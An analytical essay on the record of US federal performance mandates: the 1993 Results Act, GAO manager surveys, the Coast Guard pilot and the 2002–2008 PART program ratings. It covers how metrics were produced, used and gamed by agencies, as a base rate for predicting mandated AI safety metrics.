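# What the record of US federal performance measurement predicts about mandated AI safety metrics

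## What a performance mandate is and how its record can be used to predict

A performance mandate requires an organisation to state its goals, choose metrics for them and publish the results. A metric here means a defined quantity that people use to judge progress toward a goal; federal documents usually call it a performance measure or an indicator. Nearly every US federal agency has worked under a performance mandate since Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA), which requires strategic plans, annual performance plans and annual performance reports. Auditors and scholars have studied the Act for three decades. Lawmakers are now writing similar requirements for artificial intelligence, and the Act's record may help predict how the new rules will turn out.

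### The chain from goal to outcome

Every such mandate is based on an assumed chain of events. An agency sets a goal, picks a metric for it, collects the data and reports the figures. Someone then uses the figures to change a decision, such as by moving staff or dropping an activity, and the change leads to a better outcome. *Effectively Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act* (1996), a guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, groups the chain into three steps: define the mission and desired outcomes, measure performance, and use the information.

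Congress can order an agency to write down a goal and can check whether a report arrived, but it has no comparable way to make a manager think differently after reading the report. Kamensky argues in *Managing Performance*, a history of the federal effort, that the 1993 law secured a supply of plans and metrics without creating enough demand for them. Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration at Georgetown University, argues in *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government* that metrics improve nothing until they change somebody's judgment. He also concedes that evidence of performance systems causing better government performance is "remarkably thin". Researchers therefore often study how officials use metrics, which they can at least survey, instead of studying results.

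Much depends on whether the metric counts inputs, outputs or outcomes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency budgets and management, defines these terms in its standing instructions to agencies (OMB 2025). Inputs are the resources consumed, especially time and money. Outputs are the quantity of products or services delivered, such as inspections completed. Outcomes are the desired results or effects in the world.

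The Coast Guard's marine safety programs illustrate inputs, outputs and outcomes. *Using Outcome Information to Redirect Programs* (Kowalewski 1996), a Coast Guard commander's account of the service's GPRA pilot, reports inputs of about $460 million a year and 3,400 staff in the mid-1990s. The programs' best-known output was inspections. A Coast Guard plan from later in the decade lists between 32,000 and 35,000 vessel and barge inspections a year. The outcome was deaths among people working on the water, which the pilot expressed as a rate per 100,000 workers.

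For years the Coast Guard managed by an output, the number of inspections it carried out. But according to GAO, equipment and material failures accounted for only 18 percent of reported casualties between 1982 and 1991 in the towing industry, where tugs and towboats move barges. Human factors accounted for 62 percent. Most of the casualties were deckhands, and most of them fell overboard. Hull inspections do little to prevent such falls, so the Coast Guard could have doubled its inspections and prevented few deaths. Its first business plan, dated January 1994, replaced inspection counts with outcomes, and the Coast Guard moved resources toward training and guidelines developed with the industry. GAO reported that the towing death rate fell from 91 per 100,000 in 1990 to 27 in 1995.

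Later figures make the success less clear. The *Annual Safety Report* (2017) from the U.S. Coast Guard and the American Waterways Operators, the towing industry's trade association, records 13 crew deaths in 1995, 22 in 1996 and 29 in 1997, the worst year in a series that runs from 1994 to 2016. Deaths later fell, to between four and nine a year from 2010 on. GAO also measured the earlier fall from 1990, four years before the business plan, and the first joint team with the industry began work only in November 1995, under a partnership that the U.S. Coast Guard (2002) describes as recently formed at the time. The new approach may have saved lives in the long run, but the five-year drop is poor evidence that it did.

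Managers are reluctant, with good reason, to answer for outcomes, which Kowalewski calls "things you don't control". Kamensky relates that when the Department of Labor negotiated job-training targets with the states around 2000, it used the previous year's figures as the baseline. A recession followed, and states missed their targets for reasons unrelated to their training. As a compromise, OMB's instructions let agencies use an output as a metric if there is a reasonable connection, and preferably a strong positive correlation, between that output and the outcome they want.

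### Four kinds of use, and Goodhart's law

Performance information use means consulting metrics when making decisions, as distinct from collecting and reporting them. In *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2009) and later work, Moynihan sorts what officials do with metrics into four kinds.

Purposeful use, the kind reformers hope for, means that officials consult the data to make a program work better. For example, the Coast Guard broke down its figures on oil spills and found that spills under 100 gallons made up 93 percent of all spills but only 3 percent of the volume spilled. Its investigators had been giving every spill the same attention, so it redesigned the investigations to spend less on the small ones.

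Passive use is compliance in which officials do the minimum the rule requires and make no further use of the information. In his reading of GAO's surveys of federal managers, Moynihan also counts managers as passive users if they use metrics only within the measurement system, to refine the metrics or set the next round of goals. *Delivering a High-Performance Government*, a chapter of the President's 2024 budget, lists a tendency to favor compliance over usefulness to agency leaders among the federal system's persistent problems.

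In political use, officials advocate for their program by choosing and presenting figures that show it in a good light, often to the people who fund it. The figures can be accurate. The Coast Guard, for example, used its plan to show Congress the value of its programs. For fiscal year 1995, Congress gave it $5 million and 100 staff positions more than it had requested, and the Senate's report cited the soundness of the plan.

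Perverse use raises the number at the expense of the goal. A job-training program that must report how many of its graduates find work can enrol people who would have found work anyway, which Moynihan calls cream-skimming. He also lists invented data, neglect of anything unmeasured, and changes to a goal that make one year hard to compare with the next.

This last danger is an example of Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy. The law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone rewards a metric, it tracks the goal because the same work moves both. Once a reward depends on the metric, people look for the easiest way to move it, which may do nothing for the goal. A count of ship inspections carries some information about safety if inspectors pick the riskiest ships. But when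 their careers depend on the count, they have a reason to pick the ships that take the least time, and the correlation that justified the metric breaks down.

According to Moynihan, gaming is more likely when the financial, career or reputational rewards are strong, and when the metric captures only part of the goal. People have little reason to game a metric that carries no consequences, but they also have little reason to look at it.

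### Predicting from similar cases

The aim is to predict whether plans that require objectives and metrics for AI will produce the required documents, whether those documents will change anyone's decisions, and whether AI will be safer as a result. Some of these plans, such as the AI for Agency Impact Act, a bill in Congress, would bind agencies that use AI. Others bind the companies that develop the most capable models. Some state laws now require these companies to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks.

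One way to predict how a new case will turn out is to set its details aside and look at how similar cases turned out. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this method in the 1970s because planners tend to study their own project closely and forget how often similar projects run late.

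GPRA itself shows how the method can go wrong. In 1993, the obvious reference class for GPRA was the earlier attempts to run federal agencies by plans and numbers. *Government Performance and Results Act*, an entry in a legal sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), names the main ones: the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System of the 1960s, then Management by Objectives and Zero-Base Budgeting in the 1970s. It describes most of GPRA's predecessors as having largely failed to take root, although a version of the 1960s system survives at the Department of Defense. A forecaster using that base rate would have expected GPRA to fade within a few years, but it is still in force.

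The most likely reason is that GPRA is a statute, while the earlier systems were presidential directives, a difference that ACUS points out. Officials can wait out a directive until the next president arrives, but a law is harder to wait out. In December 2020 OMB deleted the performance section from its instructions to agencies, complaining, as MeriTalk reported, that Congress had not held a hearing on performance data for years. The next administration restored the section, as OMB's *Recommitting to Good Government* announced, and the Act remained unrepealed throughout. A forecaster in 1993 would therefore have gone wrong on the legal basis, which was visible at the time, though nobody could have told from the earlier cases how much it would matter.

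The cases in a reference class may always differ from the new case in the respect that matters. For AI, one such difference may be that private developers have competitors and customers, while agencies have an appropriations committee. Another may be that some of the harms that most worry lawmakers have never happened, so there is no baseline for them. It is therefore sensible to draw on more than one class. Federal agencies have the longest record. Private firms under comparable duties are a second class, and the AI mandates that have already produced documents are a third, which is small and recent but most like the mandates being predicted. A prediction that all three support deserves more confidence than one that rests on a single class.

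### Five questions for every case

Ellig (2009) argues in *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?* that GPRA should be held to the standard it sets for agencies, which must show that their programs achieve what they were meant to achieve. That standard can be applied to any performance mandate, and asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

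1. Did the organisation produce the document on time?
2. What did the document cost?
3. How many metrics were there, and were they valid?
4. Did any decision change?
5. Did the outcome improve?

The questions follow the order of the chain, and a mandate can do well on the early ones but fail the later ones. The Coast Guard pilot provides an example of an answer.

The office had produced three plans by 1996, at little cost. Kowalewski estimates that planning and evaluation took about four full-time staff, a tenth of one percent of the programs' workforce, plus $20,000 for computers and software. Turning the office's existing business plan into its first GPRA plan took half a day. Half a day slightly understates the work the mandate required, because the office had wanted a business plan anyway and had begun work on it before GPRA became law.

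The office had nine performance goals, each with one or two metrics, and getting the metrics right took far more work than choosing them. Mariners underreported minor injuries, so the office counted deaths instead. A suspicious drop in deaths in 1990 and 1991 came from a change of database. Even after correction, the death rate varied more from year to year than the improvement the office was trying to detect, so it had to measure against a fitted trend line. Counting disasters on passenger vessels didn't work because only four accidents in 15 years had killed more than six people, too few to show whether the risk was rising or falling. The office switched to counting lesser accidents that could have become disasters, and found that their rate was rising.

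Validity covers both whether the metric tracks the goal and whether the data behind it are accurate. GAO graded the two separately in a later review of the Coast Guard's main metrics. It found that the search and rescue metric had weaknesses but reliable data, while the marine environmental protection metric was sound but had weak data.

The Coast Guard's decisions changed in ways an outsider could check. It withdrew or relaxed its internal standards for how often field offices had to carry out each activity, except where a law or treaty required them, which freed about half a million work hours a year. It also picked six activities to scale back or end. Similar evidence is worth looking for elsewhere, since almost any organisation will say it takes its metrics seriously.

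The office met or exceeded seven of its eight outcome targets in the first year and five of seven in the second. The towing deaths of 1996 and 1997 are the reason to treat two good years with caution. Answering the fifth question requires many years of data and ideally a comparison with what would have happened without the mandate, which few of the cases can offer.

The pilot is also a favourable example, because an officer in the service wrote the account and GAO chose the case to illustrate good practice.

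### The federal laws from 1993 to 2024

GPRA has gathered a family of related statutes, most of which OMB lists as the basis for its current instructions.

| Year | Law | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Government Performance and Results Act | Strategic plans, annual performance plans and annual reports, with pilots first and the first strategic plans due in September 1997 |
| 1994 | Government Management Reform Act | Audited financial statements for the whole of each of the 24 largest agencies |
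| 1996 | Information Technology Management Reform Act | Goals and metrics for agencies' information technology |
| 2002 | Chief Human Capital Officers Act | A senior official for the workforce in each large agency |
| 2010 | GPRA Modernization Act (signed January 2011) | Priority goals, named responsible officials, quarterly reviews and a single public website |
| 2014 | Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act | More authority for chief information officers over technology spending |
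| 2016 | Program Management Improvement Accountability Act | A senior official for program and project management in each large agency |
| 2018 | Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (signed January 2019) | Evaluation officers, chief data officers and plans for gathering evidence |
| 2024 | Federal Agency Performance Act | A statutory footing for agencies' yearly reviews of their strategic objectives |
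| 2024 | Eliminate Useless Reports Act | A duty to identify outdated or duplicative reports in budget documents |

The Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire the White House used to score federal programs from 2002 to 2008, is not in the table because no statute created it.

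## The 1993 Results Act: plans and reports in every agency

### What agencies had to write

The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* specified what each of the three documents had to contain. The strategic plan had to cover at least the next five years and include six elements: a mission statement, general goals (some of them about outcomes), how the agency would reach those goals, how its yearly targets related to them, outside factors that could interfere, and the program evaluations the agency used. Agencies had to consult Congress while drafting the plans, and only federal employees could write them. The first strategic plans were due on September 30, 1997, and agencies had to update them at least every three years.

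The annual performance plan sets targets for a single year. It must cover every program activity in the agency's budget, and each target must be "objective, quantifiable, and measurable". The agency must also name its indicators and explain how it will check the data. For work that is hard to quantify, OMB can approve an alternative form, in which the agency describes in words a minimally effective program and a successful one, precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether the program meets the description.

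The annual performance report then compares results with targets. The first reports, on fiscal year 1999, were due by March 31, 2000. The Act sets no penalty for missing a target, but the agency has to explain why it missed and give a schedule for meeting the target, or say that the target was impractical and recommend what to do about it.

The Act was also meant to benefit managers. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GPRA Report* (1993) describes pilot projects that would give managers more flexibility in return for commitments to better performance. An agency could ask for waivers from administrative rules, such as limits on staffing levels, if it accepted responsibility for a specific goal.

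### Why the law started slowly

Seven years passed between the signing of the Act and the first annual reports. In the meantime OMB had to find at least ten agencies to try out performance plans and reports during fiscal years 1994 to 1996.

One sensible reason for the delay was that agencies needed practice. In Government Executive's *'Long, long overdue'* (2023), an oral history of the Act, the former GAO official Christopher Mihm recalls a survey of more than 100 federal organisations that John Kamensky ran for GAO before the law passed. Most said they already had plans, goals and metrics. When Kamensky checked, he found many of the answers overblown and concluded that the agencies could not tell outputs from outcomes.

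Jonathan Breul, then at OMB, also remembers tactical reasons for the voluntary pilots. Richard Darman, the budget director in the George H.W. Bush administration, told him to keep the bill's sponsor, Senator William Roth, "happy" but to "do nothing". Voluntary pilots achieved both, because the law would have no practical effect while Darman was in office. They also made the bill look nearly free, because official estimates could treat the cost of an optional exercise as negligible. Breul was recalling this thirty years later, but his account is unflattering enough to be believable.

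OMB had far more volunteers than it needed. According to its report on the pilots, *The Government Performance and Results Act* (1997), 28 departments and agencies ran more than 70 pilots, which covered about a quarter of the federal civilian workforce. OMB concluded that agencies could measure virtually everything they did in some manner. But it found that agencies in the pilots often wrote goals that nobody could measure in practice, without using the alternative form that the Act provides for such cases. Some agencies described the processes they would use instead of the results they wanted. OMB attributed this to managers' familiar reluctance to be held accountable for outcomes.

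The Act's offer of flexibility in exchange for accountability fared worse. Agencies asked for 61 waivers. OMB and the other central agencies refused nearly 60 percent of them, mostly because the rules were set by statute and the Act gave nobody the power to waive statutory requirements. Congress had also capped the size of the federal workforce in 1994, which ruled out the waiver many agencies wanted most. OMB decided that the few small waivers left would not make a credible test, and it ran no flexibility pilots. Agencies therefore entered the full program with their reporting duties intact and very little of the promised flexibility.

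### The first plans and their grades

By the summer of 1997 most of the large agencies had draft strategic plans, and Congress decided to grade them. The House majority leader, Dick Armey, had organised teams of congressional staff around the 24 largest agencies, with help from GAO specialists. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight describes the grading scheme in a report on its proposed *Government Performance and Results Act Technical Amendments of 1998* (1998). Each plan could earn up to 105 points on ten criteria, seven from the Act and three from its legislative history and official guidance.

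The drafts averaged 29.9, ranging from 62 for the Social Security Administration to 6.5 for the Department of Labor, whose draft left out five of the six elements the law required. The final plans arrived a few weeks later and averaged 46.6, and all had at least some content under each of the six elements. The teams still considered only two of the 24 adequate, those from Transportation (75) and Education (73).

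The improvement in scores shows that agencies respond to public marks, though the committee took it as evidence that grading works. NASA's score rose from 23.5 to 67 between early September and the end of the month. NASA can hardly have changed how it ran its programs in that time. It had rewritten a document, and the congressional teams had shown OMB the marking scheme beforehand.

The Republican majority also used the grades to support a bill that would have made every agency submit a new strategic plan by September 1998. The committee's Democrats objected that the agencies had met the deadline and complied with the statute, and that redoing six-month-old plans was an odd way to reduce waste. Mihm, testifying for GAO, told the committee that the plans met the law's minimum requirements but often gave little sense of what the agencies were trying to achieve. The bill never became law. Edward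 DeSeve had argued against it on behalf of OMB, but in the oral history he describes the first strategic plans as "less than strategic and barely plans".

### How many metrics, and of what kind

GPRA has a reputation for multiplying metrics, but counts are hard to find. GAO's *Managing For Results* (2005) contains a few. The Federal Aviation Administration had 31 key metrics in its strategic plan and tied part of its employees' annual raises to them. The Department of Labor negotiated targets with every state on 17 indicators for job training, or 850 targets a year for the fifty states. Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals had ten metrics for cardiovascular care alone.

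It is plausible that GPRA increased the number of metrics within programs, but these figures don't establish it, because none can be compared with an earlier figure to show growth. Labor's 17 indicators were also based on a separate statute, the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Some of the early evidence even suggests the opposite, since several of OMB's pilot agencies substantially cut their goals and indicators and produced shorter, more informative plans as a result.

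Much better evidence that metrics spread to more programs comes from GAO's surveys of federal managers in 1997, 2000, 2003 and 2007. Each used a random sample of mid-level and senior civilian managers at the 24 largest agencies. The 1997 survey (GAO 1997) went to about 1,300 managers, and about 72 percent returned usable answers. The 2000 survey, reported in GAO's *Managing for Results* (2001), sampled 3,816 of about 93,000 managers, and about 70 percent responded. The 2003 survey had a comparable design. The 2007 survey sampled 4,412 of about 107,000 managers, and about 70 percent of those eligible responded.

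GAO asked managers whether they had metrics for their programs and, if so, to what extent they had each of five types: output, efficiency, customer service, quality and outcome. It also asked to what extent they used the information for tasks such as setting priorities. Managers answered on a five-point scale from "no extent" to "very great extent", and GAO's published figures usually combine the top two points.

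The surveys show outcome metrics spreading faster than output metrics, the opposite of the drift toward outputs that OMB saw in some of the pilots. GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2004) reports that in 1997, 38 percent of managers had output metrics to a great or very great extent and 32 percent had outcome metrics. By 2003 the figures were 54 and 55 percent. The share of managers who called the difficulty of finding meaningful metrics a serious hindrance fell from 47 to 36 percent.

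The averages hide large differences between agencies. In 2000, 63 percent of managers at NASA and at the Department of Housing and Urban Development reported having outcome metrics, compared with 17 percent at the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare. The figures also depend on the managers' own judgment of what counted as an outcome. GAO's questionnaire defined the term, but Kamensky's earlier survey had shown how generously agencies could interpret such questions, and GAO did not inspect the metrics behind the answers.

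### Having metrics and using them

The surveys are best known for a different result, which is that managers acquired metrics much faster than they took to using them.

| Percentage of managers who reported | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having metrics for their programs | 76 | 84 | 89 |
| Having output metrics | 38 | 50 | 54 |
| Having outcome metrics | 32 | 44 | 55 |
| Using metrics to set priorities | 66 | 56 | No significant change from 1997 |
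| Using metrics to allocate resources | 62 | 53 | No significant change from 1997 |

*All rows except the first count answers of "great" or "very great" extent. The two rows on use leave out managers who did not answer on the scale.*

Government Executive's *Survey finds managers aren't using Results Act measures* reported that GAO called the drop in 2000 "disturbing". By 2003, reported use had mostly recovered. Between 41 and 66 percent of managers reported substantial use for each of nine management tasks. None of these figures was significantly higher than in 1997, and the figure for adopting new approaches or changing work processes was significantly lower. The 2007 survey showed the same pattern. According to Ellig's summary, GAO found that managers increasingly had metrics but that the use of those metrics for significant decisions had improved little.

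The fall between 1997 and 2000 is probably smaller than it looks. The 2000 figure of 56 percent for setting priorities counts only managers who answered on the scale. As a share of all managers it was 45 percent, so about 80 percent answered. Fewer managers had metrics in 1997, so fewer could answer. If the share answering rose in line with the share who had metrics, about 48 percent of all managers used metrics to set priorities in 1997, against 45 percent in 2000. On that reading, few managers stopped using metrics, and the average fell because the Act supplied metrics to many managers who had no particular use for them.

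That is still a disappointing result for a law meant to change how managers manage. The true result is probably worse, because federal managers surveyed by Congress's auditors had a reason to give the more favorable answer. In 2003, ten years after the Act passed, 20 percent of managers told GAO they had no knowledge of it.

Managers' lack of flexibility may be part of the explanation. In 2000, 63 percent of managers said their agencies held them accountable for results, but only 36 percent said they had the authority they needed to help achieve the agency's goals. A manager who cannot move staff or money has little reason to study figures on where those resources would do the most good.

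Some managers did use their metrics, and GAO's 2005 report collects examples. The Small Business Administration ran centers where entrepreneurs could use computers and get help with business plans. It had designed the centers to need almost no staff, but its cost data showed that they took up about $11 million of employees' time. The agency withdrew from the centers because of this cost and because computers had become much easier for entrepreneurs to get. This is a good example of purposeful use, because the agency acted on figures that contradicted what it believed.

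The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used survey data on seat belts to find out what made people wear them. It found that police enforcement worked when combined with advertising about it, while teaching the public about safety did little. By 2003 the agency had persuaded 43 states to join its Click It or Ticket campaign. Belt use rose from 11 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2004. But NHTSA began this research in the 1980s, so it is hard to credit GPRA.

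An example from the veterans' hospitals is more ambiguous. One hospital in a regional network was scoring badly on a heart failure metric, which tracked whether departing patients had received six kinds of instructions, such as how to monitor their weight. Patients who ignore these instructions often end up back in hospital. The network added compulsory fields for the six instructions to its electronic records, and within the year the hospital's score rose to fully satisfactory. The score could have risen because more patients received the instructions, or because staff recorded more of what they were already doing.

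GAO chose the agencies in this report partly because their managers reported relatively high use of metrics, and for most of the examples it did not check whether outcomes improved.

### The favourable evidence

In its 2004 review, GAO concluded that the Act had laid "a solid foundation" for managing by results, a more favourable overall judgement than one might expect from its survey results. The review drew on the 2003 survey, eight focus groups, interviews with political appointees and a close reading of documents from six agencies.

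In 1992, before the Act, GAO found that many agencies collected figures on individual programs, but few had results-oriented information about the agency as a whole and few reported any of it publicly. Ten years after the Act, all the large agencies did so. Their plans also improved. In fiscal year 1999, 40 percent of the agencies GAO reviewed could show a direct link between expected performance and the money requested for each activity, and by 2002 almost 75 percent could. OMB officials told GAO that the Act had given them a basis for overseeing agencies, and the White House program ratings that began in 2002 would have been difficult without it.

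A foundation is something others might build on, however, and GAO called the evidence mixed on whether managers were using the information more.

In his study, Ellig tried to show that the Act did more than generate documents. He reasoned that if GPRA affected how managers worked, agencies that took it seriously should have more managers with useful metrics. To measure seriousness, he used scores from the Mercatus Center, the George Mason University research center where he worked, which graded the 24 largest agencies' performance reports every year. He compared these scores with agency averages from GAO's 2000 and 2007 surveys, the only two large enough to provide them. He used a regression to adjust for other possible influences, including an agency's size, the kinds of programs it ran, its political leaning and how committed its managers thought its leaders were.

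In agencies with better reports, more managers tended to have performance metrics and, for most purposes, more used them. Where a report scored ten points higher, about 4 percentage points more managers had outcome metrics, and about 3 points more used metrics to set or revise their goals. Report scores were not reliably linked to using metrics to reward staff, set individual job expectations or manage contracts. Where ten percentage points more managers thought their leaders were strongly committed to results, about 5 points more had outcome metrics. Ellig concludes that GPRA has been more than a compliance exercise.

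The result is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since an agency whose managers already have good metrics will find it easier to write a good report. One of the three Mercatus criteria was evidence that the agency's leaders used performance information to manage. The score was therefore partly a measure of use and would be expected to correlate with other measures of use. The sample is also small, with 46 observations and 15 explanatory variables. Because the Act covered all 24 agencies, there was no comparison group.

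The congressional grades of 1997 offer a rough check on Ellig's findings. In 2000, more than half of managers at seven agencies used metrics substantially to set priorities. Those agencies' final strategic plans had received an average grade of 46.8, almost exactly the average for all 24 agencies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had the highest use (64 percent), though its plan had received a below-average grade of 40.5. Use was lowest (26 percent) at the National Science Foundation, which had the third-best plan, with 69 points. This doesn't refute Ellig, because he studied annual reports rather than strategic plans and the survey came three years after the grades. But it suggests that a well-written plan doesn't show that an agency is using it.

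### Radin's objections and the defenders' reply

Beryl Radin, a scholar of public administration, thinks the problem lies in the design of the law. One of her objections, which Ellig reviews, is that the Act imposes a single template on programs that have little in common. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has to fit all its work, including medical research, health insurance and grants to states, into one strategic plan. Her other objection is that, under the separation of powers, a federal agency answers to both the president and a range of congressional committees, which often want different things from it. They may not agree on the single set of goals that a plan requires.

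Evidence supports both points. The worst drafts in 1997 came from sprawling departments such as Agriculture, Interior and Labor, which submitted separate plans for their components under a thin overview. Ellig's figures imply that the share of managers using metrics to set priorities would be about 22 percentage points lower at an agency that spent its whole budget on research than at one that delivered services directly. This helps explain why managers at the National Science Foundation were the least likely in government to set priorities by metrics, even though they were the most likely to say that their leaders were committed to results.

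The Act's schedule did not account for elections. GAO pointed out that an agency might have to update its strategic plan a year before a presidential election and then start again for the winner.

The Act's defenders reply that it is more flexible than Radin allows. It has the alternative form for work that is hard to quantify, and it requires agencies to consult Congress because goals are open to dispute. GAO also found that fewer than a quarter of managers in 2003 shared the worry that Congress was reluctant to use performance information. John Koskinen, who ran management policy at OMB in the 1990s, recalls in the oral history that lawyers at the Department of Labor insisted nobody could measure their work. When he suggested that the department try doing without them, they began to list what they did and discuss how to measure its impact.

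Koskinen is right that most people can come up with metrics under pressure, but this answers only part of Radin's objection. She can accept that nearly any program can produce numbers and still doubt that numbers from very different programs belong in the same plan, or that a plan can settle questions Congress and the president have not. The defenders' stronger argument is that the law survived, which gave Congress the chance to fix some of its faults in 2010.

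### The answers for GPRA

1. **Did agencies produce the documents on time?** Yes. The 24 largest agencies all delivered strategic plans by the 1997 deadline, and the first annual reports followed in 2000. This is the Act's clearest success, and it came after three years of pilots and a great deal of pressure from Congress.

2. **What did they cost?** Nobody seems to have worked it out. OMB described the pilots' costs as low but never added them up, and no pilot received extra money. It also suspected that agencies were reluctant to ask for any, since this would mean admitting that they had been managing without metrics. When the Congressional Budget Office examined the 1998 bill, it said that costs might rise substantially at a few agencies but could not estimate by how much. Kowalewski's figure of about four full-time staff for one part of the Coast Guard is one of the few numbers available.

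3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** More programs had metrics, and managers said that more of these metrics concerned outcomes. Validity is harder to judge. When GAO read six agencies' plans for fiscal year 2004, it had more confidence in the data than it had had five years earlier, but it still found inconsistent or limited accounts of how agencies checked their figures. In the reports for 2002, results were missing for a significant number of goals.

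4. **Did decisions change?** Some did, as at the Small Business Administration. But across the government, managers were no more likely to report using metrics in 2003 than in 1997, while the share who had them rose by 13 percentage points.

5. **Did outcomes improve?** There is no good evidence either way. In 2003 GAO asked managers whether the Act had improved their agency's ability to deliver results to the public. Only 23 percent agreed to even a moderate extent, and 38 percent said they had no basis to judge or that the question did not apply to them.

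## The White House program ratings of 2002 to 2008

GPRA requires agencies to report their results but attaches no budget consequences to them. OMB argued that the law was well-intentioned but "did not meet its objectives" (quoted in Gilmour and Lewis, *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, 2005). In 2002 the George W. Bush administration began grading individual federal programs so that it could consider their performance when drafting the president's budget. OMB graded them with a questionnaire, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). PART therefore offers a test of whether officials use metrics more when money may depend on them.

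### How OMB scored a program

OMB and the agencies first had to agree on what counted as a program. In *Implementing OMB's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, Gilmour (2006) found their choices inconsistent. OMB graded the whole Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had a budget of more than $500 million, as one program, and separately reviewed a college scholarship program that cost about $1 million a year.

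Program officials then drafted answers to 25 to 30 questions, mostly yes-or-no, and attached their evidence. The OMB examiner who handled the program's budget decided which answers to accept. Officials who disagreed could appeal to the examiner's superiors, and a few appeals succeeded each year. The questions fell into four sections with different weights.

| Section | Weight | Typical question |
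|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% | Does the program address a specific and existing problem? |
| Strategic planning | 10% | Does it have a few long-term metrics that focus on outcomes? |
| Management | 20% | Does it use strong financial management practices? |
| Results | 50% | Has it made adequate progress toward its long-term goals? |

Each section had a score out of 100, based on the share of questions that earned a "yes". The total was the weighted sum of the four. For example, a program with 100 for purpose, 75 for planning, 86 for management and 33 for results would get:

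(100 × 20%) + (75 × 10%) + (86 × 20%) + (33 × 50%) = 20 + 7.5 + 17.2 + 16.5 = 61.2

A program was rated "effective" with a score of 85 or more, "moderately effective" from 70 to 84, "adequate" from 50 to 69 and "ineffective" below 50. The program in the example is therefore "adequate", although it earned only a third of the points for results. A program could even be rated "adequate" with no points for results, because full marks in the first three sections gave it 50 points.

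OMB had a fifth label, "results not demonstrated", for programs that lacked acceptable metrics or data, whatever their score. According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2005), half of the 234 programs graded in 2002 received it. OMB meant the label to be neutral, but departments dreaded it. The White House also graded whole departments with red, yellow and green lights, and a department could not get a green light for performance if 10 percent or more of its programs had kept the label for over two years. Gilmour reports that GAO officials believed some departments would rather have a program rated "ineffective" than "results not demonstrated".

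### What a good score showed

In *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, Heinrich (2011) tested whether OMB gave higher scores to programs with better evidence. Three researchers read OMB's reviews of 95 Department of Health and Human Services programs from 2002 to 2007. For each question in a review, they recorded whether the program had given figures, only a description, or no evidence, and whether any evidence came from outside the program.

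Most of the evidence was weak. Only 9 percent of the programs had outside evidence of progress toward their long-term goals, and about half offered no evidence of how they compared with similar programs. OMB's examiners marked such programs down. The average results score was 42 out of 100. Scores were on average 17.5 points lower for each of the five results questions that a program answered without evidence. When Heinrich adjusted for the type of program and for differences between agencies, the difference fell to about 7 points. Scores were about 5 points lower for each answer with only descriptive evidence.

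The examiners thus seem to have applied their own standard of proof. But a program can work well without a study to prove it, and Heinrich notes that some programs earned points for evaluations that other organisations had started. The scores are better evidence of how well a program could document its results than of how good those results were.

Gilmour's interviews support the same conclusion. He spoke to staff from 25 programs in four departments and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), focusing on programs whose ratings had risen. Officials from several of them explained the rise in almost identical words: "We learned how to take the test." None said they had made significant management improvements or redesigned the program to get a better rating.

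Departments also put different amounts of effort into the test. More than a third of the State Department's programs had the top rating, "effective", in the 2007 budget, compared with 3 percent at the Department of Education. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, had made the ratings a priority, and his department kept asking OMB to reassess programs rated below "effective". OMB's manager for PART told Gilmour that Education's leaders accepted low ratings because they hoped to get badly designed programs changed.

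Gilmour still thinks the ratings captured real differences. Senior career officials who had been through several reviews generally told him that the better programs in their bureaus had received higher scores. They could not say whether an 80 at the State Department meant the same as an 80 at the Education Department.

The metrics behind the scores were also flawed, because OMB pressed programs to measure outcomes even where outcomes were a poor guide to performance. One Department of Energy program moves nuclear weapons around the country. Nobody has ever stolen nuclear material in the United States, so a count of thefts would be zero whether security was good or bad. The program instead counted outputs, such as the number of secure transport vehicles in operation, and OMB accepted them. The State Department's border security program considered counting how many prohibited people it stopped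 from entering the country. Its managers dropped the idea when they realised that better security would discourage such people from trying, and so lower the count.

OMB was less flexible with Job Corps, a job-training program that GAO examined. Trainees could stay for up to two years, and studies indicated that those who completed their training generally earned higher wages. But OMB judged efficiency by cost per participant, which rises the longer a trainee stays. Labor Department officials proposed using cost per day of training instead, which would have given the program less reason to hurry people out, but OMB rejected the proposal.

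### What a score was worth in the president's budget

Gilmour and Lewis tested whether scores affected funding by analysing the president's proposed budget for fiscal year 2005. That budget covered 223 programs that OMB had first graded a year earlier and 176 that it had just graded for the first time. They used regressions to relate each program's score to the percentage change in its proposed budget. They adjusted for the program's age and type and for three rough signs of its political support: its department, its recent budget growth and the party in power when it began. They left out programs whose budgets changed by more than 100 percent.

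In both groups, a score ten points higher went with a budget change 4 to 5 percentage points more generous. This is a large effect, since the same programs' budgets had been growing by about 4 percent a year. But scores were far from a reliable guide to budget changes. The veterans' compensation program and the State Criminal Alien Assistance Program both scored 15, yet the president proposed 16 percent more money for veterans' compensation and no money for the State Criminal Alien Assistance Program.

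This correlation could arise because the administration gave higher scores and more money to programs it already liked. Gilmour and Lewis therefore looked at changes in scores between the two years, reasoning that a program's politics hardly change in a year. A ten-point rise again went with a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points. That makes favouritism a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the programs themselves requested most of the reassessments and OMB may have treated favoured programs more kindly.

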